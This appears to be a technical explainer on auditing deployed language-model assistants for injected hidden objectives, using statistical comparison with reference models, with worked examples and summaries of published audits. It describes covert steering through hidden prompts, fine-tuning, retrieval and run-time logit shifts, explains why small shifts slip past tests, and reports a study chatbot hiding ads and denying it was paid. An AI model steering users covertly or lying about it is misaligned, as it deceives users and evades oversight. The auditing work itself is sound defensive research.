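# Detecting an injected hidden objective by comparing a model's outputs with a reference model

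## What the comparison is meant to show

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Hundreds of millions of people now ask chat assistants built on these models what to buy, how to eat and what to make of the news. The company that serves an assistant, its provider, can tune or configure the model in ways that users cannot see, and could use this to secretly favour one brand, party or person. Such an undisclosed goal is a hidden objective, and putting it into the system is an injection.

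An outside auditor who suspects a hidden objective can see a model's replies but not the provider's intentions. The auditor sends the same prompts to a target model and a reference model. The target is the deployed assistant, including any instructions, document search or filters the provider has added. The reference model represents how the target would behave without the hidden objective. If the replies differ by more than would be expected by chance, the difference needs an explanation.

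### Replies as draws from a distribution

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, and the serving software then draws one token. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

P(reply | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

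A model can give different answers to the same question, but it draws them from the same probability distribution. A hidden objective that affects what users read has to change that distribution, making some replies more likely and others less likely.

Suppose people ask an assistant to recommend a product in a market where brand A is one of several sensible choices. The reference model recommends brand A in 30% of relevant replies, and the target model recommends it in 36%. Over a million such replies, the target makes 60,000 extra recommendations. A user who gets one of them sees nothing odd, because the reply may be accurate and well argued, and the reference model often recommends brand A too. The target is only 1.2 times as likely as the reference to recommend brand A (0.36 divided by 0.30), so a single reply is very weak evidence of a shift. An auditor can detect the shift only by collecting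 many replies and comparing the rate of brand A recommendations with a reference rate.

A hidden objective can affect the wording around recommendations as well as the recommendations themselves, which are easy to count. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) uses the term "Probability Placement" for undisclosed commercial influence on the distribution of an assistant's replies. A provider could make a product more likely to appear, make it more likely to be described with words such as "reliable", or make a competitor's drawbacks come up more often than the product's own. Political influence can work similarly. An answer about regulation can focus on consumer protection or on compliance costs and be entirely true either way, so a provider could push one view just by changing how often each kind of answer appears.

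### Where an objective can enter

A provider can inject an objective in several places. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or rewards, goes deepest because it changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A cheaper method is a hidden system prompt, which is text that the provider places before the user's message. It might tell the model to prefer brand A wherever it fits. Many assistants also use retrieval, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. If the provider fetches mostly pages that favour brand A, the model will recommend brand A more often, even without an instruction to do so.

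The remaining place is the draw itself. The serving software can change the token probabilities at run time, after the model has computed its scores and before the draw. Camargo writes this as

z′(w) = z(w) + λ·s(w)

where z(w) is the model's own score for token w, s(w) measures how well that token serves the objective, and λ sets the strength of the push. The effect is to multiply each token's probability by exp(λ·s(w)) and then rescale so that the total is one again. The push need not be large. If the choice of brand came down to a single token, and brand A's token had a probability of 30%, adding about 0.27 to its score would raise it to 36%. Competing brands all remain possible. That makes this kind of steering harder to find than outright censorship, which sets the probability of a forbidden output to zero and so leaves an edge that an auditor can run into.

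Providers already alter token probabilities for innocent reasons. Text watermarking, for example, biases sampling toward a pseudorandom set of tokens so that software can later recognise the text as machine-made. Camargo treats it as a precedent because it shows that a serving system can systematically push a model's choices while the text still reads well. All four routes can lead to the same distribution of replies, so no one can tell from output alone which of them a provider used.

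### Chance, error and distance

Two samples of replies almost never match exactly, even if they come from the same model. An auditor therefore starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference to find. In the running example, the null hypothesis is that both models recommend brand A at the same rate. A statistical test is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether the data are strong enough to reject that assumption.

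Suppose the auditor collects 100 replies from each model and reports a difference whenever the two counts of brand A differ by at least 6. If both models in fact recommend brand A 30% of the time, chance alone will produce such a gap in more than a third of audits. This false-positive rate, the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, is far too high to support an accusation. Requiring a gap of at least 13 lowers it to about 5%, a common ceiling, but makes real differences easier to miss. If the target's true rate is 36% rather than 30%, the gap will reach 13 in only about 15% of audits. This percentage is the test's power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. With power this low, finding no difference is very weak evidence that there is none. Collecting 500 replies from each model raises the power to about one half with the same 5% ceiling.

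Auditors also need a number for how far apart two distributions lie, and such a number is a divergence. Camargo gives the two standard ones. Total variation adds up the gaps in probability over all outcomes and halves the sum. With only two outcomes, "recommends A" and "does not", the example gives

½ × (|0.36 − 0.30| + |0.64 − 0.70|) = 0.06

Total variation determines the best accuracy possible when guessing which of two equally likely models wrote a single reply. A guesser who knows both rates and looks only at whether the reply recommends brand A can be right at most 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The total variation between whole replies is at least 0.06, and can be larger because the texts may differ in other ways.

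Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, weighs each outcome by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities:

0.36 × ln(0.36 / 0.30) + 0.64 × ln(0.64 / 0.70) ≈ 0.0083

The KL divergence measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much evidence an average reply from the target provides against the reference. An auditor who knew both rates exactly would need about 360 replies, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1. The order of the two models matters, since swapping them gives 0.0080. The starting rate matters too. If a brand rises from 1% to 7%, it also gains 6 points and the total variation is still 0.06, but the KL divergence is more than nine times as large. Promotion of an obscure brand is therefore much easier to detect than an equal gain for a brand the model already favoured.

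### What the auditor can see

How an auditor gets these numbers depends on their level of access. With black-box access, the lowest level, the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. The auditor then has to estimate the 30% and the 36% by counting replies, with the noise just described. Camargo notes that many commercial services offer only black-box access.

With token-probability access, the auditor also sees the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, or for the top few. If a prompt restricts the answer to a single token, the auditor can read the values 0.36 and 0.30 directly and compute both divergences for that prompt without sampling hundreds of replies. The result still covers only the prompts the auditor thought to try.

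With access to the weights, an auditor can also run the model independently, compute the probability of any reply and examine the calculations inside the network. But the service people use may depend on a hidden system prompt, a retrieval index or run-time changes to the probabilities, none of which are in the weights file. Camargo's central complaint about current audits is that they treat the weights and the service as the same thing. To inspect the rest of the service, an auditor needs the provider to share the actual prompts, retrieval sources, serving settings and records of when they changed.

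### Ads beside the answer, influence inside it

Some commercial influence in chatbots is disclosed. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States on its Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that the ads are labelled "sponsored" and visually separated from the answer, and that the company selects them by the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. The ad business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

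Other companies have made different choices. Microsoft put ads into Bing Chat, now Copilot, in 2023. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts that Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Early in 2026, Search Engine Journal described Anthropic as marketing its refusal to run ads, while Google was still keeping ads out of its standalone assistant.

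These ads are labeled, so outside researchers can study them without a reference model. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit in which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa set up 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts and recorded the ads shown to them. Accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get ads, and the ads were mainly for consumer goods.

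Influence inside the answer has no such marker. OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." This promise concerns the distribution of ChatGPT's answers, which a reader of individual answers cannot check, and it comes from the company that earns the advertising money. Ads and answers may also become harder to separate. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", business-sponsored chatbots that put promotion inside a conversation, though one the user enters by clicking an ad.

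### Whether people notice

The need for an audit would be smaller if users could spot promotion themselves. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether they can, using their own chatbot, in *GenAI Advertising*, published in a journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*. Their software sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics, inferred a profile of the user from the chat history, and imitated an advertising auction by picking a product at random from ten listed for the topic. A hidden prompt then instructed the model to work the product subtly into its reply. For example, the reply to someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app.

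The team recruited 200 people in the United States through an online research platform, excluded 21 who did not complete the study adequately, and analysed data from the remaining 179, although the group sizes it lists add up to only 176. The recruitment notice described a study of the chatbot's personality and did not mention advertising. Each participant used one of three versions: without ads, with unlabelled ads, or with ads and a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Participants did three set tasks and one of their own choosing, used the chatbot freely for a few minutes, and then rated it before being asked about advertising.

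In the four groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of participants noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. "I did notice coursera and linkedIn but never felt it was sponsored," one wrote. The label did not help much, because about half of the people shown it did not notice it. GPT-4o users with unlabelled ads rated the chatbot as more helpful and more credible than those without ads did. Some participants mistook the advertising links for references. There was also no general drop in quality that would have revealed the promotion. The advertising version of GPT-4o mini scored 62.2% on a broad test of knowledge, against 64.6% for the plain version, and 28.2% against 30.8% on a coding test. The two scored about the same on four other tests.

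This promotion was much more obvious than a shift from 30% to 36%. The researchers set the advertising frequency to its maximum, so any reply even remotely relevant to the product advertised it, and the average conversation contained almost eight placements. If half the users miss the label on promotion that dense, they seem unlikely to detect a few extra recommendations in a hundred. The evidence is limited, because each group had only about 30 people, the measures were largely self-reported, and nobody had told participants to look for ads. The study shows that unsuspecting users overlook promotion, but it is weaker evidence of how a forewarned user would do.

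Some participants noticed the advertising, and Tang and colleagues think many of them did so because the chatbot behaved unlike ChatGPT, which 173 of the participants had used before. One said the advertising was fairly obvious because most language models do not advertise. These people were in effect comparing the chatbot with a reference model they remembered. Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it answered no.

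### What is documented

A provider that wanted to steer its assistant secretly would face no technical obstacle. Tang and colleagues did it with prompts and a list of products. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that when Wu and colleagues tested 23 leading models, a soft nudge from the operator led most of them to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

There is much less evidence that providers do this in the products they sell. In the experiments just described, the researchers themselves did the steering. Camargo writes that his paper demonstrates feasibility and does not establish that any major provider uses undisclosed political or commercial steering of token probabilities. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, report that OpenAI has said it will not put personalised ads within ChatGPT's replies. Auditors have found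 provider-specific behaviour in DeepSeek and Meta AI, but a difference between providers does not by itself prove a hidden objective, let alone a paid one. None of this rules out secret steering, since the people affected would have difficulty reporting it.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) mentions "rampant speculation" among users who believe they have seen paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. They may be right, but individual responses cannot show it, because an assistant that nobody has paid could still recommend brand A 30% of the time on its merits, and users would see those recommendations every day.

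## Choosing the reference model

In the running example, the reference model recommends brand A 30% of the time. In a real audit, the auditors have to choose which model supplies that figure. The reference should match the target in everything except the hidden objective, but auditors can rarely get such a model. They have four main candidates, ranging from a copy of the target's weights to a group of competitors' models. A reference that has less in common with the target leaves more innocent explanations for a difference in their outputs.

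### The same weights, run by the auditor

When a company hosts a model whose developer has published the weights, an auditor can download those weights, run them independently and send both copies the same prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this approach, comparing each hosted model with "a certified reference model of the expected configurations". Because both copies start from the same training, a difference has to come from something the host did afterwards, such as injecting an objective or substituting another model.

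Providers also make routine changes that have the same effect. They store weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation) and use different serving software. Many also change the template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message before it reaches the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the number of input tokens reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, with the number that the official template should produce. They found that 44% departed from the template, and some of these hosts had added a system prompt. Because the token count gives only the length of an added prompt, it can't show whether the prompt carries a hidden objective or just reads "You are a helpful assistant."

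Running the weights can also be expensive. *Ventor-QTest*, a Tencent study (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), cites the official guide for the open model Kimi K2. The smallest set-up the guide lists for long inputs needs 16 data-centre GPUs, the chips that run these models.

Even an exact copy of the weights fails as a reference if the developer trained the objective into them before publishing. Both copies would then recommend brand A 36% of the time, and the difference would be zero. One example is R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked it 30 questions on each of 96 topics that are politically sensitive in China. On 66 of the topics, every reply was either a refusal or a stock answer favourable to China. They report that this censorship is in the weights DeepSeek distributes as well as in its online chatbot, so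 an auditor who used those weights as the reference would see the same refusals from both models. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, warn that products built on the weights can inherit such constraints without their users knowing, which would make those products poor references too.

### The same weights at another host

An auditor who cannot run the weights can use another company's copy of the same open model as the reference. If the outputs differ, at least one of the two hosts has changed something, but the auditor can't tell which. Such differences are common. Wu and colleagues sent 12 fixed prompts, many times each, to DeepSeek's official service, which they used as the reference, and to six other hosts of the same model. They then estimated the KL divergence between each host's short answers and the reference. The estimate was −0.0007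 for the official service against itself, which is within error of zero, and between 0.12 and 0.57 for the other six, far more than chance would produce. The shift from 30% to 36% is a KL divergence of only 0.0083, although Wu and colleagues used a different kind of prompt.

The six hosts were probably not all pursuing hidden objectives. Wu and colleagues list several ways an honest host can differ, including its serving engine, tokenisation, request batching and numerical routines. Comparing the target with several hosts of the same weights helps somewhat. If the target recommends brand A more often than all of them, a quirk in one reference host cannot be the reason.

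### An earlier snapshot of the service

Neither of these options is usually available for a closed model, because the developer keeps the weights private. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that an auditor therefore can't compare a proprietary model's token probabilities with those of a copy the auditor runs. Auditors of resellers can instead use the developer's official service as the reference. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 28 resold endpoints and found 7 inconsistent with the official version. This can expose a reseller, but it doesn't help when the developer is the suspect, because the official service is then the target.

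The auditor can still compare the service with its own past. If the target recommends brand A in 36% of replies today and recommended it in 30% of replies to the same prompts last year, something changed in between. The cause may be a hidden objective, but providers also replace models, update their knowledge, revise safety rules and move to new hardware. The comparison will not reveal an objective that was already present last year. The auditor also needs replies to the right prompts from that time, unless the provider still serves the old version. Wu and colleagues mention several methods for tracking a service continuously, some of which need only one output token per query. Continuous tracking at least lets the auditor date a change and compare it with the provider's release notes.

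### A panel of other providers' models

The weakest candidate is a panel of models from other companies. A difference from the panel means that the target departs from what is common among its competitors. Companies differ in training data, house style and policy, so a panel does not provide a single reference rate. Suppose seven other models recommend brand A at rates between 22% and 41%. A target that recommends it 36% of the time looks unremarkable, even if its rate was 30% before the provider injected the objective. A panel is therefore better at detecting large departures, such as a refusal to discuss a topic, than slight commercial favouritism.

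A reference model can also show which behaviours the target shares with other models. When Naseh and colleagues examined an existing collection of 1,156 China-related prompts, they found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of them, largely because the requests were unsafe. For their own collection, they discarded any prompt that one of three other models flagged as unsafe or harmful, then kept the remaining prompts that R1 censored.

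Government evaluators use panels too. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US reference models. The language of the prompts affects such results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points when prompted in Chinese but only 7% in English.

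A competitor's model can also have the target's objective if its developer trained it on the target's outputs. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model censored its replies to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores on three reasoning benchmarks stayed largely the same. But training on a model's outputs does not always transfer the objective. Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs censored their replies to at most 0.3% of the 10,030 prompts in the collection.

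### An audit with eight models

Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, used a panel of reference models in a statistical test. They studied eight models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cohere Command R+, Jamba 1.5 Large, Mistral Large, DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek-R1 on AWS, Meta's public Llama 4 chatbot (Meta AI Chat) and the open model Llama 4 Maverick. When one was the target, the other seven formed the panel. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions on topics sensitive in China, 100 on topics sensitive in the United States and 50 about Meta.

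Their first score uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two replies is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For model M, with K models and N questions, the score is

D(M) = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ (1/(K − 1)) × Σₖ≠M distance(eᵢ(M), eᵢ(k)) ]

where eᵢ(M) is the embedding of M's reply to question i. In words, it is the average distance between M's replies and everyone else's. A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that they vary equally, then checks whether the target's score exceeds the panel's.

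For the second score, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite acted as judges and graded every reply for evasion, slanted framing and refusal. The finest of their four scales ran from 1 for a neutral reply to 10 for full censorship. If sᵢ(T) is the target's grade on question i, then

dᵢ = sᵢ(T) − median of sᵢ(k) over the other seven models

D(T) = median of dᵢ over all questions

Arbabi and Kerschbaum used medians because the steps between grades may not be equal. They tested the result with a bootstrap, randomly resampling the questions 20,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the gap between target and panel each time.

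| Questions | Target | Embedding score, target / panel | p-value | Judged gap on the 10-point scale, GPT-5.2 / Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | DeepSeek's own service | 0.0561 / 0.0227 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 6 / 7 |
| China | R1 on AWS | 0.0286 / 0.0318 | 0.999 | −0.5 / 0 |
| United States | DeepSeek's own service | 0.0296 / 0.0278 | 0.08 | 0 / 0 |
| United States | R1 on AWS | 0.0274 / 0.0285 | 0.89 | 0 / 0 |
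| Meta | Meta AI Chat | 0.0520 / 0.0272 | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.75 / 2.5 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0303 / 0.0344 | 0.99 | 0 / 0 |

The p-values are for the embedding score. Each is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the target deviates no more than the panel. Arbabi and Kerschbaum report a deviation when the p-value is below 0.05. They found one on China in DeepSeek's own service but not in the AWS version, and one on Meta in Meta AI Chat but not in the open Llama 4. Since each pair shares an underlying model, they conclude that deployment matters as much as the base model.

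For DeepSeek, this is hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' finding that the published weights are themselves heavily censored. The two results may both be right, because the teams asked different questions and hosts can set up the same weights differently. But an auditor should not assume that a rehosted copy of R1 is a clean reference.

Arbabi and Kerschbaum treat the questions as the random sample, so a very small p-value shows that the target deviates consistently across questions, not that such a deviation is rare among models with no hidden objective. When they tested each model in turn as the target on the US questions, the embedding score flagged Meta AI Chat and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the latter with a p-value of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Neither judge flagged either model, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the result to style. They recommend screening with the embedding score, which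 takes little compute, and using the judges for confirmation.

They also recommend this rotation as a check on any new panel. A panel member that stands out on both scores may have an objective of its own, and the auditor should remove it or audit it separately. A panel whose members agree can still be biased, since they may come from the same region or have similar training data. Most of the models here came from Western companies, and Arbabi and Kerschbaum warn that a panel of, say, Eastern models could give different results. For example, DeepSeek's refusals to discuss Tiananmen Square would look normal if every panel member also refused.

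They tested the scores on a known injection by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of replies from DeepSeek's own service and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with DeepSeek's replies making up 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the data. Both scores rose with DeepSeek's share, and the deviation was detectable after a single pass through the data. This is good evidence that the scores track the strength of an injection. However, even the smallest share was a quarter of the training data, and the injected behaviour was conspicuous evasion, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a panel could detect six extra brand recommendations in a hundred.

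### A second topic as a control

The US questions served as a control. If R1 simply wrote in an unusual way, DeepSeek's service should have deviated on American politics as well as on China, and it did not. The same idea works for brands. Suppose brand A makes running shoes, and the auditor also counts recommendations of brand B, a headphone maker of similar standing that nobody suspects of paying. If the target recommends brand B in 33% of replies and the reference in 30%, the target may just lean toward well-known names. The shift that still needs an explanation is

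(0.36 − 0.30) − (0.33 − 0.30) = 0.03

or half of what it first seemed. The correction has a price, because the auditor now has to estimate four rates instead of two, and each adds noise.

The correction can matter. Meta AI Chat's embedding score exceeded the panel's by 0.0248 on the Meta questions and by 0.0063 on the US questions, so perhaps a quarter of the first gap reflects its general style. The control topic also has to be far enough from the suspected one. DeepSeek's service scored higher than usual on questions about censorship at Meta, although those questions did not directly concern China. An auditor who had used them as the control would have subtracted part of the effect under investigation. A deviation confined to one topic may still not come from a hidden objective, because the provider may be following local law or a published policy.

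### Comparing the reference with itself

Before testing the target, the auditor needs to know how much two runs of the same model differ. To measure this in their method for checking resellers, Fang and colleagues collect obscure factual questions to which the reference model gives the same numerical answer each time, right or wrong, and then ask the same questions again. Across 16 commercial endpoints, the share of answers that changed ranged from 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 16.2% for GLM-4.7-Flash. A 10% mismatch would therefore be suspicious for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but normal for GLM-4.7-Flash.

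The calibration also has to allow for uncertainty in that share, because for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.3% is only about 3 changed answers out of 224. Fang and colleagues therefore use the upper 99% confidence bound on the true rate, which here is about 4.4%. They report a difference only if at least that many mismatches would have less than a 5% chance of occurring at that rate, which takes 16 or more mismatches in 224 answers. The rule produced no false alarms in 16 trials that compared a model with itself.

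Both sides of the comparison also need the same sampling settings. Temperature is the most important, because it controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. If a reply depends on one choice between brand A at 30% and a rival at 70%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lifts brand A to 36% even without a hidden objective. Providers do not always disclose the temperature or let users control every setting that affects sampling. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek gave users only partial control in March 2025. Length limits should also match, because a longer reply has room for more brands. For open models, the auditor should also check that both copies receive the same tokens, using the token count that Wang and colleagues used to find hidden prompts.

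The provider's system prompt is harder to match because the auditor usually cannot see it. Wang and colleagues added different system prompts to five open models without changing the weights. For three of the models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to make a common test of text differences report a change. Fang and colleagues ran the same test on five commercial models under six combinations of role prompt, temperature and retrieval, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. Both teams were checking which model was running, so any alarm caused by a prompt was false. An auditor looking for a hidden objective cannot dismiss such an alarm, because the prompt may contain the objective. The auditor should instead run the reference with a range of ordinary prompts and see how much brand A's rate varies. If it stays between 28% and 32%, the target's 36% stands out. If it ranges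 from 25% to 38%, a harmless prompt could explain the target's rate.

Some variation remains even with identical settings. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same additions in a different order can change the last digits. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then differs too. Even greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most likely token, is affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy outputs changed with the type and number of GPUs and with the number of requests processed together, and that using 32-bit numbers almost removed the variation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) got different outputs on identical hardware by switching between two 16-bit number formats.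 Hosted services also batch many users' requests, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), citing Thinking Machines Lab, gives as a main reason why the same prompt can produce different replies.

Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several hosts of two open models and to their own copies. Under greedy decoding, the outputs never matched exactly. A mismatch between individual texts is therefore not evidence of tampering. Rounding errors can cause such mismatches, and there is no obvious reason for them to consistently favour one brand, but auditors can measure any such effect by running the reference model on different hardware and at different precisions and counting how often brand A appears in each run.

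Hosted references can also change over time, so the auditor should repeat the comparison on several occasions and alternate queries between the reference and the target. Wu and colleagues measured one host, DigitalOcean, in four further batches, and its divergence from the official service stayed between 0.12 and 0.15. The gap was therefore not temporary, though four batches are too few to rule out occasional larger changes.

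## Testing whether the outputs differ at all

Once auditors have chosen a reference model and matched its settings to the target's, they can test whether the two models' replies come from the same distribution. An omnibus test checks for any difference between two distributions, so it suits an auditor who suspects a hidden objective but cannot name the brand, party or person it favours. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt, the target gives each possible reply the same probability as the reference does.

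The number of possible replies makes it hard to test whether two models' outputs differ. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹ possible ten-token replies. An auditor who counted identical replies would often find none, even when comparing a model with itself. Omnibus tests therefore need a way to measure partial similarity between replies.

### Comparing replies position by position

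Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic from the general theory of testing, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two replies are. Their preferred choice, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token:

k(y, y′) = number of positions i at which yᵢ = y′ᵢ

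The MMD then combines three averages of this score:

MMD = (average k between pairs of reference replies) + (average k between pairs of target replies) − 2 × (average k between a reference reply and a target reply)

If both models draw from the same distribution, a target reply resembles a reference reply as much as it resembles another target reply, and the averages cancel except for chance variation. A clearly positive value means each model's replies resemble one another more than they resemble the other model's.

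Suppose an auditor sends one prompt three times to each model and gets two-word replies. The reference model returns "Try B", "Try B" and "Buy B". The target model returns "Try A", "Try A" and "Buy A". Within each sample, one pair of replies matches in both positions and two pairs match in one, so the average is 4/3 matches per pair. Of the nine pairs with one reply from each model, five match in one position and four in none, so the average is 5/9.

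MMD = 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 5/9 ≈ 1.56

A permutation test shows whether 1.56 is large. The auditor pools the six replies and divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, which gives 20 splits. If the null hypothesis is true, it makes no difference which model wrote which reply, and all 20 splits are equally likely. The real split and its mirror image give 1.56, eight others give 0.44, and the remaining ten give −0.67. The p-value is the share of splits that reach the observed value, or 2/20 = 0.10.

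So three replies per model cannot produce a p-value below 0.05, even though the models never named the same brand. Four per model would allow 70 splits and a p-value as low as 2/70, about 0.03. Real samples have too many splits to list, so software shuffles the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times. Gao and colleagues mostly used an alternative that can have more power but needs many more reference replies. They repeatedly drew both samples from the reference model and recorded how much the MMD varied by chance.

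An appendix to *Model Equality Testing* shows that MMD with the Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose half the reference's replies are "A is cheap" and half are "B is reliable", while the target's are split evenly between "A is reliable" and "B is cheap". Each word appears at each position equally often in both sets, so the true MMD is exactly zero, even though all the praise for reliability has moved from brand B to brand A. A kernel that counts only identical replies would detect the change, but it needs enormous samples when replies are longer.

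### What the string test detects

Gao and colleagues first tried this string test on models they had altered themselves. Five open models each continued 25 short Wikipedia extracts, in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. The reference was the model at full numerical precision, and the target was the same model at lower precision or with a text watermark. With an average of 10 continuations per extract, or 250 from each model, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a false-positive rate of 5%. It was much weaker against the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

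That experiment compared tokens, but commercial services often return only text. When Gao and colleagues compared characters instead, the test lost power. For Llama 3.1 8B, it still detected 4-bit quantisation in every trial, but it detected the watermark in only 32% of trials and 8-bit quantisation in 7%, barely above the false-positive rate.

The watermark result is relevant because a watermark works by the same mechanism as run-time steering. This one added 2.5 to the scores of its favoured tokens throughout the reply, about nine times the increase needed to raise brand A from 30% to 36%. The comparison is inexact because a watermark's favoured tokens change from step to step, while a brand's stay the same. Still, a test that misses the watermark in two out of three trials is unlikely to detect a small increase for one brand name.

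The results for fine-tuning are more encouraging. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 programming examples and tested it with the same kind of Wikipedia prompts, which were unrelated to programming. The test's power was above 50% after one pass through the training data. An objective injected by fine-tuning may therefore leave traces in outputs on topics far from its target, so an auditor could find them without guessing the topic. The traces would show only that someone had changed the model, and they might be fainter if the provider trained on fewer examples or adjusted fewer weights.

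Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, that served four Llama models. Each audit cost at most a dollar. Serving a model at 16-bit precision is common and harmless, so they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 endpoints. The outputs of one, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, differed from those of the published model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs do.

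These figures describe services in the summer of 2024, some of which changed within months. Anyscale withdrew its endpoint that August, and Together had altered its prompt template by October. The test also did not show why the 11 endpoints differed. The cause could have been quantisation, a watermark, fine-tuning or a wrongly implemented setting.

### Ranking each reply against the reference

Zhu, Ye and colleagues take a different approach in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They reduce each reply to one number, which measures how unusual it is for the reference model. The procedure has four steps:

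1. The auditor sends each of 100 prompts to the target once, and draws 100 replies to the same prompt from a local copy of the reference.
2. For each token of a reply, the auditor looks up its rank when the reference model orders all possible next tokens from most to least likely. The reply's score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
3. The auditor works out what share of the 100 reference replies score lower than the target's reply. This is the target reply's percentile for that prompt.
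4. The auditor checks whether the 100 percentiles, one per prompt, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If a reply has four tokens with ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2, its score is (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 4, or about 0.52. If 62 of 100 reference replies score lower and 5 score the same, the auditor picks the percentile at random between 0.62 and 0.67. Without this randomisation, ties would make the percentiles cluster even for identical models.

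When the target and the reference are the same, the target's reply is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference's replies, so the percentiles should be uniform. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from that. With n percentiles in ascending order, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, it computes

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [ (2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎ ]²

The first term in the square brackets is where the i-th percentile would fall if all n were evenly spaced. With four prompts, the percentiles 0.10, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90 give an ω² of 0.02, while 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.61. In large samples, ω² exceeds about 0.46 by chance only 5% of the time. A large ω² can mean that the target's replies are too unusual or too typical for the reference.

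*DiFR* (2025) notes that the string test needs only text samples from both models, while the rank test needs the reference model's token scores, which usually limits it to open models.

Zhu and colleagues wanted a measure that also covers providers who alter only some replies. They simulated providers that sent a share q of requests to an altered model and the rest to the genuine one, and estimated the test's power at each value of q from 0 to 1. The power AUC is the area under the curve of power plotted against q. It would be close to 1 for a test that detected even a tiny share of altered replies, and 0.05 for a test that couldn't detect alterations at all, because that test would still raise false alarms 5% of the time.

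Both tests used 100 replies from the target. The rank test used one reply to each of 100 different prompts, and the string test used 10 replies to each of 10 prompts.

| Change to the model | Rank test, power AUC | String test, power AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak prompt (two models, three prompts) | 0.858–0.895 | 0.753–0.816 |
| 4-bit quantisation, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit quantisation, Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
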